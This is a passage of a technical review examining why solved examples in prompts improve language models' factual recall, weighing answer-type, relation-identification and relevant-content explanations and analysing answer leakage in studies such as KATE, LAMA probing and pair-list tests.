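Random examples may also be less useful than well-chosen ones. Adolphs and colleagues found that ten random examples raised BERT-large's precision on LAMA from 32.5% to 42.1%, and that ten examples with subjects similar to the question's raised it to 44.8%. However, they did not exclude examples that contained the correct answer. When they asked BERT what Rodmarton is, for instance, they gave it the example "Nantmor is a village", and Rodmarton is also a village. This leakage probably explains some of the extra gain from similar examples. It probably also explains part of why random examples helped more than they did in Cao and colleagues' study.

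The most obvious limit is that Cao and colleagues tested only masked models, which fill in blanks, and left GPT-style models for later work. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* reports that DeBERTa, a masked model with 1.5 billion parameters, benefits from additional examples in much the same way as a GPT-3 model of similar size, but did much worse than the GPT-3 model on closed-book questions. If masked models recall fewer facts to begin with, they are poorly suited to testing whether examples improve recall, because no example can help a model recall a fact it hasn't stored.

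### Correcting GPT-3's bias on LAMA

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on LAMA and found that it leaned towards common answers, such as "America", when the correct answer was rarer. They tried to remove this bias with a method they call contextual calibration.

They first replaced the subject with a meaningless string, as in "N/A was born in", and left any examples in place. GPT-3's probabilities for the next token then show what it tends to answer when it knows nothing about the subject. The researchers averaged these probabilities over three such strings and used them to adjust the probabilities for the real question. For classification tasks, dividing by the averaged probabilities worked better. For tasks where the model generates its answer, which include LAMA, subtracting worked better:

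adjusted score of y = P(y | real subject) − P(y | meaningless subject)

For example (with invented numbers), suppose GPT-3 assigns "America" a probability of 0.25 and "Sweden" 0.15 as someone's birthplace. If it assigns them 0.20 and 0.02 when the input is "N/A", subtracting these gives adjusted scores of 0.05 and 0.13, and the answer changes from America to Sweden.

| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, accuracy on LAMA (%) | No examples | One | Four | Eight |
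|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 23.5 | 48.9 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| Corrected | 30.1 | 49.0 | 61.8 | 63.6 |

The correction raised accuracy by 6.6 points without examples and made almost no difference with them. It therefore reduced the gain from eight examples from 40.3 to 33.5 points, or by about a sixth. Examples apparently do the work of the correction as well as something more. (The paper also reports a smaller GPT-3 model, but its LAMA figures are identical to those for GPT-2, so one of the two sets is presumably a copying error.)

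The remaining 33.5 points could still come mostly from the examples showing what type of answer to give. Subtracting a general preference for common words doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a city or a year, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure separately whether the model gave the right type of answer and whether it chose the right answer within that type.

Answer leakage also explains part of the gain. When Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although a repeat was correct for only 24.7% of the questions. The 24.7% depends on the questions and examples, not on the model, so it should be about the same for the largest GPT-3. Four examples raised that model's accuracy by 38.5 points. Even if it got every question whose answer was in the prompt wrong without examples and right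 with them, leakage could account for only about 25 of those points.

GPT-3's tendency to repeat answers is also relevant to the experiment with BERT. Cao and colleagues excluded every example that contained the correct answer, so any answer BERT copied from the prompt was wrong. If BERT tends to copy as GPT-3 does, the examples would lower the correct answer's in-type rank by pushing wrong answers of the same type above it. That could hide a real improvement in choosing among answers of the right type. Counting how often BERT's wrong answers came from the examples would show whether this happened.

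### Replacing examples with instructions

If examples only signal the type and format of the answer, a clear instruction should work just as well. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* on four GPT-style models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They used nine classification datasets, with tasks such as labelling a film review as positive or negative, and gave the models five random examples.

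They divided the gain from examples into three parts. The first comes from answers that were not among the permitted labels before and now are. The second comes from answers that meant a permitted label but had a form the scoring program didn't recognise. The third, which they call discrimination, covers answers that were valid both with and without examples:

discrimination = (number changed from wrong to right − number changed from right to wrong) / number of questions

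The first two parts were positive for every model and dataset and made up most of the gain. Discrimination was small and unstable, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model. Among valid answers, examples corrected many but made a similar number wrong, much as they did with BERT's in-type ranks. An instruction that listed the permitted labels worked about as well as the examples. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that using random English words as labels gave accuracy 5 to 16 points lower than using labels drawn at random from the permitted set.

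These results extend the type view to GPT-style models, but the view is easier to support for classification than for factual recall. A film review contains the information needed to classify it, whereas a model has to recall a birthplace from its weights. Long and colleagues also found that discrimination improved considerably when they chose examples similar to the question, so their negative result applies to random examples.

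*Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models store but don't produce, provides some informal evidence for the type view in factual recall. Its researchers revised an instruction for Llama and Mistral models until the models consistently gave the right type of answer, such as a person for "married to". After that, they saw no meaningful variation in performance between wordings. The type view predicts this, but the researchers were looking for a usable prompt and did not compare instructions with examples. Multiple-choice tests of factual recall, where every option already has the right type, provide evidence against the view.

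## The view that examples identify the relation and give access to stored facts

Wu and colleagues got higher scores on a multiple-choice test when they replaced worded prompts with lists of solved examples. Every option on the test had the right type, so the examples should not have helped if they only signal the type of answer. Wu and colleagues argue that the examples identify the relation the model should look up. In this view, examples give the model access to a fact it has already stored, without adding any facts about the subject of the question.

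One of their prompts shows how a relation differs from a type. After "Albert Einstein 1879, Peter Grünberg", Llama 2 7B continued with 2007, the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize in Physics. When the prompt included three more laureates with their birth years, the model gave 1939, his birth year. Both answers are years from Grünberg's life, so the extra examples seem to have changed which relation the model looked up.

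### Choosing among relations

A formula makes the view precise:

P(y | C, x) = Σ_r P(r | C, x) × P(y | x, r)

Here x is the subject of the question, y is a possible answer, C is the set of examples, and r is a relation, such as birth year or prize year. P(r | C, x) is the probability that the prompt is about relation r. P(y | x, r) is the probability that the model would answer y if the relation were certain to be r. This second probability depends on what the weights store about x. The sum runs over all relations.

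Suppose a hypothetical model would give Grünberg's birth year as 1939 with probability 0.6 if the prompt clearly asked for birth years, and his prize year as 2007 with probability 0.8 if it clearly asked for prize years. If the prompt is ambiguous and the model assigns probability 0.3 to birth years and 0.7 to prize years, then 1939 gets 0.18 and 2007 gets 0.56. If more examples raise the probability of birth years to 0.95, leaving 0.05 for prize years, then 1939 gets 0.57 and 2007 gets 0.04. The added examples change the most likely answer without changing the stored facts.

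The last factor in the formula does not include C, which amounts to assuming that examples make no further difference once the relation is certain. Anyone who thinks examples supply useful content would reject this assumption.

The formula is a special case of one from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each possible explanation and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Where the formula has a relation, theirs has a "latent concept", a hidden property that makes a document coherent. For example, short biographies may all give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts such text better if it infers the pattern, and it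 can do the same when a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie.

Applied to relations, Bayes' rule gives

P(r | C, x) ∝ P(r) × P(C, x | r)

where P(r) is how likely the relation was before the model read the prompt, and P(C, x | r) is how well the relation predicts the prompt. If each example doubles the odds of the right relation against a wrong one, five examples turn even odds into 32 to 1. Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the right concept wins out. Their proof requires each example to carry more information than the noise that comes from joining unrelated examples, since ordinary text rarely goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi".

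They tested the theory on small models trained on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. When the training documents came from a single concept, more examples did not help, and when the prompts used concepts absent from training, the models failed. This suggests that the models were selecting a pattern they had already learned. However, the artificial documents contained no facts about people or places, so the experiment does not show whether examples leave factual knowledge unchanged.

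*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with real facts. The prompt paired Siri with Apple and the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer was the producer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country, so the example fits two relations. The model's answer also fits the type view, because the example may have signalled only that the answer should be a country. Grünberg's two years are better evidence for the relation view, although they come from a single question.

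The formula also implies that the correct answer will sometimes rank second, as 1939 did in the invented case. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that correct answers often appear among a model's high-probability candidates even when the model doesn't choose them. Uncertainty about the relation could cause this, but so could a weak memory of the fact.

### Pair lists

Wu and colleagues wanted to measure what models know without depending on the wording of the question. A model may know a fact but misunderstand the question, and the wording can also reveal part of the answer. For the relation "position held", for example, earlier research had found that "[subject] is elected [answer]" worked better than "[subject] has the position of [answer]", possibly because "elected" rules out jobs such as professor.

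Their solution was to leave out the question. The prompt is a pair list, which contains only subjects and answers:

Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein

To produce 1879, the model has to infer that the numbers are birth years and then recall Einstein's. In general, the prompt consists of x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₙ yₙ x, separated by spaces. Wu and colleagues call this zero-prompting because it uses no words besides the pairs. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) formally define the same task in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*. In their definition, any two pairs fit at most one relation.

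The relation does not need a name in ordinary language. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models memorised facts with an arbitrary new token standing for each relation. Models that memorised the facts without such a token could not generalise from them. The token was present during training, but a list of example pairs contains nothing that stands for the relation, so the model must infer it from the pairs.

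Wu and colleagues scored answers in free generation, where the correct answer had to appear within a fixed number of tokens after the prompt, and in their multiple-choice test with 100 options. An option's score in that test is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives "14" a probability of 0.2, then "March" 0.5 and "1879" 0.9, the date scores 0.09. This method works for long names and full dates, which LAMA excluded, and for models that divide words into tokens differently.

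They compared pair lists with prompts that Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues had collected in 2020. People had written some of these prompts, and a program had mined others from text. The comparison covered 12 relations and four models: Mistral 7B, Llama 7B, Falcon 7B and Pythia 12B.

| Average accuracy | Human-written prompts, no examples | Mined prompts, no examples | Pair lists, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
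| Free generation | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Multiple choice | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The pair lists beat human-written prompts by 16 points in free generation but by only 7 in multiple choice, so much of the larger lead probably came from the form of the answers. Their lead over mined prompts hardly changed, from 29 points in free generation to 28 in multiple choice. Many mined prompts barely express the relation, so a list of options would not make clear which fact to retrieve.

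### How many examples a model needs

To choose the length of the lists, Wu and colleagues tested several models on the birth years of 900 Nobel laureates, using five random draws of examples. With more examples, accuracy rose and varied less between draws. For each model, they found the smallest number of examples that gave 95% of the accuracy it reached with 50. More accurate models needed fewer examples. They then used 50 examples for every model to compare them all on the same prompts.

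In a separate test, Mistral 7B received a list of 200 laureates and their birth years. The probability it assigned to each correct year, given everything before it in the list, rose along the list and levelled off at about 0.85.

The Bayesian account can explain why more accurate models needed fewer examples. A model that has stored Feynman's birth year can use an example pairing him with 1918 to identify the relation as year of birth, rather than the year he won the Nobel Prize or the year he died. Without that fact, the model can infer only that the relation connects people with years.

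However, a model that knew these facts and used them perfectly could often identify the relation from a single pair. Llama 2 7B presumably knew Einstein's birth year, yet it answered 2007 after seeing that pair. The unusual format may be responsible, since few documents consist of names and years with nothing between them. Xie and colleagues' proof allows for such noise, but it does not predict how many examples a particular model will need to overcome it.

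Wu and colleagues also put relation words back into the lists for one relation, "original broadcaster", which links a television programme to the channel that first showed it. They kept the number of examples the same and inserted a phrase such as "was originally aired on" between each subject and answer. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly, depending on the model. The relation view predicts this result if 50 pairs have already made the relation clear. The result also means that, at least for this relation, the pair lists worked because of the examples and not because they left out the words.

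### Other explanations for the multiple-choice gain

Pure type guidance does not easily explain the 7-point gain in multiple choice, since every option already has the right type. In the experiment with BERT, by contrast, examples produced almost no average improvement in rank within the type. But BERT's prompts already stated the relation, while in a list of pairs, the examples have to convey it. Cao and colleagues also used ten examples instead of 50, and older models that fill in blanks. The two results are therefore compatible, and examples may matter more when the prompt does not otherwise make the relation clear.

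The gain is weaker evidence that examples give access to facts a clear question would miss, because many of the competing prompts were not clear questions. Wu and colleagues sampled three prompts of each kind per relation at random, without selecting the best. Some of the prompts are very odd:

| Relation | Human-written prompt | Mined prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Its capital [subject] is | [subject] rock band from |
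| Native language | [subject] is a native language of | [subject] descent |
| Instance of | [subject] means | [subject] and liberal |
| Manufacturer | [subject] is represented by music label | [subject] 113 |

A list of example pairs can easily convey a relation better than a prompt like "[subject] 113". The human-written prompt for native language reverses the relation, because it takes a language as its subject and a people or country as its answer. To show that examples improve access to stored facts, a study would have to compare them with the best available question.

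Fifty examples can also reveal which answers are common. Wu and colleagues required each relation to have at least 100 different answers, but did not require those answers to be equally frequent, as they are in WIKI-UNI. If an answer is correct for 5% of a relation's facts, the chance that it appears at least once among 50 random examples is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A model that tends to repeat answers from the prompt, as GPT-3 did, would then favour an answer that is correct more often than most other answers.

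This could explain part of the largest gain that Wu and colleagues highlight. For an athlete's playing position, multiple-choice accuracy was 0.17 with human-written prompts and 0.43 with pair lists. The human-written prompts included "[subject] plays in position", which is clumsy but understandable. Many athletes share a few positions, such as goalkeeper or midfielder, so the list probably often included the correct answer. Excluding examples with the correct answer, as Cao and colleagues did, would show how much of the gain remains.

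Examples can also narrow the range of plausible answers within a relation. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked models for the areas of places such as lakes. They took one example from each fifth of the range of areas in their data to avoid biasing the model towards large or small numbers. Wu and colleagues drew their examples at random, and a list of birth years that all fall between 1850 and 1960 makes 1700 an unlikely answer for the next person. This guidance is more specific than "the answer is a year", but the model can still use it without recalling anything about that person.

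Some later research still treats examples as help with format alone. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) adds one simple solved question to some of its prompts and assumes that this does not affect which facts the model lacks. That assumption is reasonable when the example is unrelated and the prompt is already clear, but it would be wrong for a list of pairs, where the prompt without examples would contain only a name.

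### A survey of 49 models

A list of pairs needs no added wording, so the same prompts can test many models. Wu and colleagues used them to test 35 base models, trained only to continue text, and 14 fine-tuned versions. The survey covered 50 relations and 20,000 facts. All of these models predate 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Larger models generally scored higher. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters averaged 0.334, and Llama 2 70B averaged 0.846. Mostly the same relations were easy or hard for different model families, with correlations above 0.6.

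Some relations were suspiciously easy. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 0.99 for publication dates and 0.98 for the dates when things were founded or began, but only 0.67 for dates of birth. Even the smallest Pythia model did best on publication dates. It is unlikely to have memorised nearly all of those dates, so the subjects or the wrong options probably contained clues to the answers. The comparison with worded prompts included no date relations, so it avoids this problem.

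Wu and colleagues may have miscalculated another result. They report that Pythia 12B recalled only 40% of the facts that the 70-million-parameter model recalled. Pythia 12B's accuracy over all facts was 65%, and it would be strange for it to do worse on facts that even a tiny model gets right. The other five model families show the same pattern. The researchers may have divided by the larger model's correct answers instead of the smaller model's, in which case the small model recalled 40% of what the large one did.

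### Lower scores after tuning for chat

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions or hold conversations usually lowered its score on pair lists. Wu and colleagues list 13 pairs of base and tuned models, and the tuned model did worse in 12. The size of the drop varied widely, as these five pairs show:

| Multiple-choice accuracy | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.832 | 0.835 |
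| Llama 2 13B | 0.771 | 0.748 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.846 | 0.739 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.793 | 0.639 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.749 | 0.511 |

They conclude that tuning reduces latent knowledge. But a bare list of names and answers looks nothing like a conversation, so tuned models may still have the facts but handle this kind of prompt badly.

Khalil and Mourad partly test this view, because their prompts state the relation. They used unfinished sentences such as "The area of X is" to ask for the areas of 100 places, and sampled 8 to 12 answers per prompt. A model got credit if its most frequent answer was within 5% of the correct figure. They also asked the tuned models through their chat interface, and reported each model's best wording.

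| Accuracy on areas | Base model, unfinished sentence | Tuned model, unfinished sentence | Tuned model, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Trouble with bare lists can't explain the large drop in the two Gemma 3 models. Khalil and Mourad also counted how often at least one of 12 samples was correct. This rate fell from 0.95 for the Gemma 3 27B base model to 0.69 for the tuned model in chat. They infer that the tuned model forgot facts, but this inference is too strong, since 12 samples may miss a fact that the model could produce in other circumstances. Tuning can also make a model's samples more alike, which would lower the rate even if the model had forgotten nothing.

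A larger test with six relations used solved examples in every prompt and varied only the weights. The tuned Gemma 3 models scored 0.085 lower than their base versions, while the tuned Gemma 2 27B scored no lower than its base version. Tuning therefore does not always reduce recall, but where it did, the examples did not fully restore it.

In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on facts it could already recall and another on facts it could not, then tested both on new questions of the same kind. The first copy scored 40.3% and the second 28.3%. Adding solved examples with written-out reasoning to the prompt raised the scores to 43.5% and 41.6%, which nearly closed the gap. The second copy gained 13 points with no further change to its weights, so it must still have stored many of the facts it had failed to recall.

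Both copies had trained on the same question format, so the examples probably didn't help mainly by showing the form of the answer. But Gong and colleagues tried three sets of prompts and reported the one that worked best for the second copy, which exaggerates how much of the gap closed. The written-out reasoning may also have helped in ways that plain examples would not.

### When the relation is clear but recall still fails

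A model can fail to recall a stored fact even when the prompt names the relation. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, showed this by teaching invented capitals to two copies of Pythia 410M. One copy learned 1,000 facts from plain statements ("The capital of A is B"). The other learned the same facts in five request forms, including "Capital of A: B". Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

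Both copies correctly completed "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts they were tested on. Neither copy had seen the prompt "- Capital of X:" in training, though it also names the relation. With that prompt, the first copy got none right and the second got 97.7%. The first copy also failed when it only had to rank the correct answer above other capitals, so the wrong answer format alone doesn't explain its failure.

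The second copy had learned to respond to a kind of request before it learned the new facts. Earlier training on currencies raised accuracy on "- Capital of X:" to 90%, almost as high as training on capitals did. In a version of the experiment with five relations, the first copy's accuracy on capitals rose from 0.2% to 81.4% when the prompt ended in "is" instead of a colon.

These results support the claim that a prompt can block access to a stored fact, but they also show that the formula P(y | x, r) is incomplete, because the probability of the answer depends on the form of the request as well as on the subject and the relation. Examples that change the words just before the answer could therefore improve recall even when the relation is already clear. Large models see many facts in many forms during training, so they are probably less sensitive to a colon than a small model that has seen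 each fact in a single sentence pattern.

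## The view that examples help by supplying relevant content

Some researchers argue that a well-chosen example shows a model which relation to look up and also supplies information relevant to the question. If the question is where Steve Jobs was born, an example giving San Jose as the birthplace of his Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak may make facts about Jobs easier to retrieve, or at least point to the right part of California. An example giving Obama's birthplace shows the same relation and type of answer but would not help in either of these ways.

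If examples help by supplying relevant content, accuracy should depend heavily on which examples a researcher chooses, whereas any clear example should work about as well as any other if examples only indicate a type or a relation. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* with 100 items from Natural Questions. For each item, they gave GPT-3 either the 10 training questions closest to it in meaning or the 10 farthest from it, along with their answers. GPT-3 scored 46.0% with the closest examples and 31.0% with the farthest. It scored 28.6% with random examples on the full test set, so the gap is probably due to the close examples helping rather than the distant ones hurting.

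### How KATE selects examples

Liu and colleagues turned this result into a method called KATE, which builds a different prompt for every question:

1. A sentence encoder, a separate and much smaller network than GPT-3, converts each training question into a vector (a list of numbers). Questions with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors.
2. The encoder converts the test question in the same way.
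3. A program scores each training question by its similarity to the test question. With v for the test question's vector and vᵢ for a training question's, the score is either the negative distance, −‖v − vᵢ‖, or the cosine similarity, (v · vᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖vᵢ‖).
4. The program keeps the k highest-scoring training questions and orders them from most to least similar.
5. It writes them out in that order with their answers and adds the test question at the end. GPT-3 then continues the text until it produces a line break.

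Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In two dimensions, a question at (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.96 with an example at (4, 3) and 0 with one at (4, −3). The search does not use the training answers or what GPT-3 has stored.

Liu and colleagues tried three versions of the encoder RoBERTa-large: one with only its original training, one also trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and one further trained on human ratings of sentence similarity. They used 64 examples for Natural Questions and WebQuestions but 10 for TriviaQA, because its questions are longer and 64 would not fit.

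| Exact match (%) | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, random examples | 28.6 | 41.0 | 59.2 |
| Nearest training question's answer, without GPT-3 | 24.0 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| KATE, original encoder | 40.0 | 47.7 | 57.5 |
| KATE, encoder trained on inference | 40.8 | 50.6 | 60.9 |
| KATE, encoder trained on inference and similarity | 41.6 | 50.2 | 62.4 |

The best encoder for each test raised GPT-3's score by 13.0 points on Natural Questions, 9.6 on WebQuestions and 3.2 on TriviaQA. (The paper's abstract gives the Natural Questions gain as 45.5%, the relative increase from 28.6.) KATE also beat the fine-tuned T5 with salient span masking on all three tests, without changing GPT-3's weights. On TriviaQA, however, similar examples chosen with the original encoder did slightly worse than random ones.

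### Number and order

On Natural Questions, Liu and colleagues varied the number of examples from 5 to 64. Accuracy rose with the number of examples for both random selection and KATE, which selects similar examples, and KATE was more accurate at every number tested.

Order mattered much less. KATE normally puts the most similar example first, farthest from the test question. This order scored 41.6% on Natural Questions, three random orders scored between 42.0% and 42.5%, and the reverse order scored 42.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may use an example more easily when it is right beside the question. But the normal order did slightly better than the reverse on the other two tests, so there is no general rule.

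Newer models can read thousands of examples at once, and careful selection matters less when they do. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) finds that similar examples far outperform random ones in short prompts, but that a single random set scores at most 5 points lower in the longest prompts. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports no significant benefit from elaborate selection across 18 datasets. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which classifies illicit online promotion, the gap between selected and random examples begins to narrow at around 32 examples. Selection can still help in long prompts. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that combining examples chosen in different ways beat purely random sets on Gemini models.

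These results may not carry over to factual questions. When a task has only a few labels, a large random set contains many useful examples of each. Natural Questions has 79,168 training questions, so even 2,000 random examples would include only 2.5% of them and would usually miss the few about the same subject as the test question.

### Test questions that repeat training questions

The main objection to KATE's results is that the nearest training question may be a paraphrase of the test question, with the correct answer attached. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often this can happen in the three datasets KATE used.

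| Share of test questions (%) | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer occurs in the training set | 63.6 | 57.9 | 71.7 |
| Training set has a paraphrase with the same answer | 32.5 | 27.5 | 33.6 |

To count paraphrases, annotators compared each of 1,000 test questions per dataset with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. Of 100 paraphrase pairs that Lewis and colleagues examined more closely, 81 differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Repeated items in Natural Questions had 2.8 duplicates on average.

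Random draws rarely include one of these duplicates, but KATE searches for the most similar questions, which makes it very likely to find them.

Lewis and colleagues also tested a program that finds the nearest training question and returns its answer. On Natural Questions it scored 26.7% overall, about the same as a fine-tuned BART model. It scored 69.4% on test questions with a duplicate in the training set and 7.0% on those where only the answer appeared there. It necessarily scored zero on the rest, since their answers were not in the training set.

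### How much copying could explain

Liu and colleagues included a similar baseline in the second row of their results. They also let all the retrieved examples vote on the answer, and the scores were about the same. KATE scored 40.0% on Natural Questions, while the baseline scored 24.0% with the same encoder, so they concluded that retrieval and GPT-3 work together.

The baseline shows that GPT-3 did more than repeat the nearest answer, but copying could still be the source of the gain, because GPT-3 already got 28.6% with random examples and similar ones added only 11.4 points. Suppose GPT-3 with random examples misses questions at the same rate whether or not the nearest neighbour has the right answer. It would then miss 71.4% of the questions that copying gets right, or 17.1% of all questions. Copying the answers to those would add 17.1 points, more than the actual gain. The same calculation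 for WebQuestions gives 14.1 points, compared with an actual gain of 6.7.

This probably overstates the effect of copying. People often ask about well-known things, so questions about them are more likely to have duplicates, and GPT-3 is also more likely to answer them correctly unaided. That could also explain why KATE gained so little on TriviaQA, which has the most duplicates but is also the test on which GPT-3 did best with random examples.

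In other ways, the baseline understates leakage. If only one of 64 examples contains the correct answer, the other 63 can outvote it in the baseline, but GPT-3 can still use it. The baseline also misses answers that are worded slightly differently from the answer key. One test question asks which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence, are modelled on. KATE retrieved an equivalent question with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". The answer key has "Persian garden", so a copied answer would be marked wrong under exact match. GPT-3 answered "The Persian gardens" with this example in the prompt, and "Shalimar gardens" with random examples.

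An example's question can also leak the answer. GPT-3 was asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, and its prompt included an example question about the statue of Zeus at Olympia. It gave the expected answer, Olympia. The answer to the example was the Temple of Zeus, so checking only the examples' answers would have missed the leak.

For another question, about where the Dewey decimal system came from, Liu and colleagues print three of the retrieved examples. These trace the formula for the area of a circle to Archimedes, the name "Jack Russell" to the Reverend John Russell, and the alphabet to the Phoenicians. GPT-3 answered "Melvil Dewey" with the retrieved examples, but had named the Library of Congress with random ones. None of the three printed examples contains the name "Melvil", so GPT-3 may have recalled it. However, KATE used 64 examples on this dataset, and one of the others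 could have contained the name.

Even if GPT-3 did recall the name, this case supports the other two views at least as well. The three examples show that "where did it come from" refers to an origin and that the answer can be a person. The Jack Russell example also shows that the answer may share a name with the subject, a surface clue like the one Cao and colleagues noticed with Apple and the Apple Watch. None of the three examples gives information about libraries or Dewey.

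### Checks for leaked answers

KATE's accuracy on Natural Questions rose as Liu and colleagues enlarged its search pool from 1,000 to 70,000 training questions, while accuracy with random examples hardly changed. They took this as a sign that a larger pool contains more relevant examples, but it also contains more duplicates of test questions. With 2.8 duplicates per repeated question, a random pool of 1,000 would include a duplicate for only about 1% of test questions. KATE's lead over random examples with the smallest pool would therefore measure its benefit with almost no leakage, but Liu and colleagues do not discuss it separately.

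In *Dr.ICL*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked directly for leaks when testing Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM. On Natural Questions, the nearest example contained the correct answer 9.0% of the time when they searched by shared words and 12.0% when they used a neural encoder. They read 100 of the encoder's 433 matches, and most paired the test question with an equivalent one. Lewis and colleagues had scored 22.2% and 26.7% by copying answers found with comparable kinds of search. The lower rates in *Dr.ICL* are hard to reconcile with those scores and may miss many leaks. Luo and colleagues do not report PaLM's accuracy with the matching questions removed.

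They also tested Flan-PaLM, a version of the model that had already trained on these datasets, and found that similar training examples still helped overall. They suggest that the examples may help the model find knowledge in its weights. A duplicate could help more simply, by supplying in the prompt an answer that the model had failed to recall.

An example very similar to the question can also supply the wrong answer. One question in *Dr.ICL* asks when new episodes of the television series *Supernatural* start, and the answer key gives October 12, 2017. The nearest example asks when the next episode comes out, and its answer is April 5, 2018. In classification tasks, *Z-ICL* (2022) found that a model's prediction is strongly biased towards the label of any example very similar to the input, and that the model usually copies the label of an identical example. If the same happens with factual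 questions, very similar examples will cause some errors as well as prevent some.

*Meta-training with Demonstration Retrieval for Efficient Few-shot Learning* (2023) compared a model's scores on TriviaQA with how often the correct answer appeared in the retrieved examples, and concluded that the model was learning to copy pieces of text. The evidence is only a correlation, and common answers may be easier to get right even when the examples don't contain them.

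### Passages that contain the answer

Cao and colleagues studied leakage more closely, using added passages instead of solved examples. The passages raised BERT's precision on LAMA from 30.36% to 41.44%. The researchers then split the questions by whether the passage contained the answer. When it did, they masked the answer and tested whether BERT could restore it from the rest of the passage.

| BERT-large, precision (%) | No passage | With passage | Change |
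|---|---|---|---|
| Answer absent from passage | 25.37 | 23.26 | −2.11 |
| Answer present | 34.83 | 64.13 | +29.30 |
| Answer masked, BERT can restore it | 39.58 | 60.82 | +21.24 |
| Answer masked, BERT cannot restore it | 28.84 | 35.83 | +6.99 |

The passage contained the answer for 45.3% of the questions, and those questions produced the whole gain. With the answer masked, precision over all questions was still 35.66%, so about half of the gain remained. Cao and colleagues call this implicit leakage. For example, if a passage says that Jobs grew up in Cupertino but the name of the state is blanked out, a reader could still infer California.

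The passage may not always have provided the missing answer. BERT may have restored some of the masked words from facts it had already stored, and the questions in that group were easier for it even without a passage. In those cases, the passage would have worked as a better prompt for facts BERT had already stored.

The gain of 6.99 points where BERT could not restore the answer is some of the best evidence that relevant content helps without giving the answer away. The passages in these cases had originally mentioned the answer, so they probably discussed the right aspect of the subject. Passages that never mentioned the answer slightly lowered precision even though they were often about the right subject, so being about the same subject does not seem to be enough.

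### Factual recall compared with classification

In *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Wei (2023) compared ways of choosing examples on 30 tasks, giving Llama 7B eight examples per question. The methods included an ordinary encoder and a search program trained on feedback from the model. For each training question x, they ranked candidate examples by log P(y | x, xᵢ, yᵢ), the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer y after seeing the example (xᵢ, yᵢ). They then trained the program to find examples like the highest-ranked ones.

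| Score (%) | Random | Ordinary encoder | Trained search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 43.7 | 58.4 | 82.0 |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied texts) | 46.3 | 50.8 | 70.2 |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 67.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| Natural Questions | 21.5 | 39.4 | 39.1 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 60.0 | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 39.7 | 42.8 | 43.6 |
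| OpenBookQA | 49.8 | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| PIQA | 79.1 | 80.7 | 81.6 |

Trained search added 24 to 38 points on the three classification tasks, but only 2.4 to 3.9 on the multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. The gain on Natural Questions was 17.6 points, an exception that Wang, Yang and Wei link to test questions that paraphrase training questions. If the dataset had no such duplicates, this gain would be strong evidence that relevant examples improve factual recall. The ordinary encoder already produced the full gain, as we would expect if most of it came from duplicates that are easy to find.

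Even the small gains on science questions may come partly from examples that give away the answer. One ARC Easy question asks for the major cause of seasonal changes, which is the tilt of the Earth's axis. The example that the trained search ranked first states the same fact in reverse, asking what results from the Earth's tilt and giving the answer "seasonal changes in the climate".

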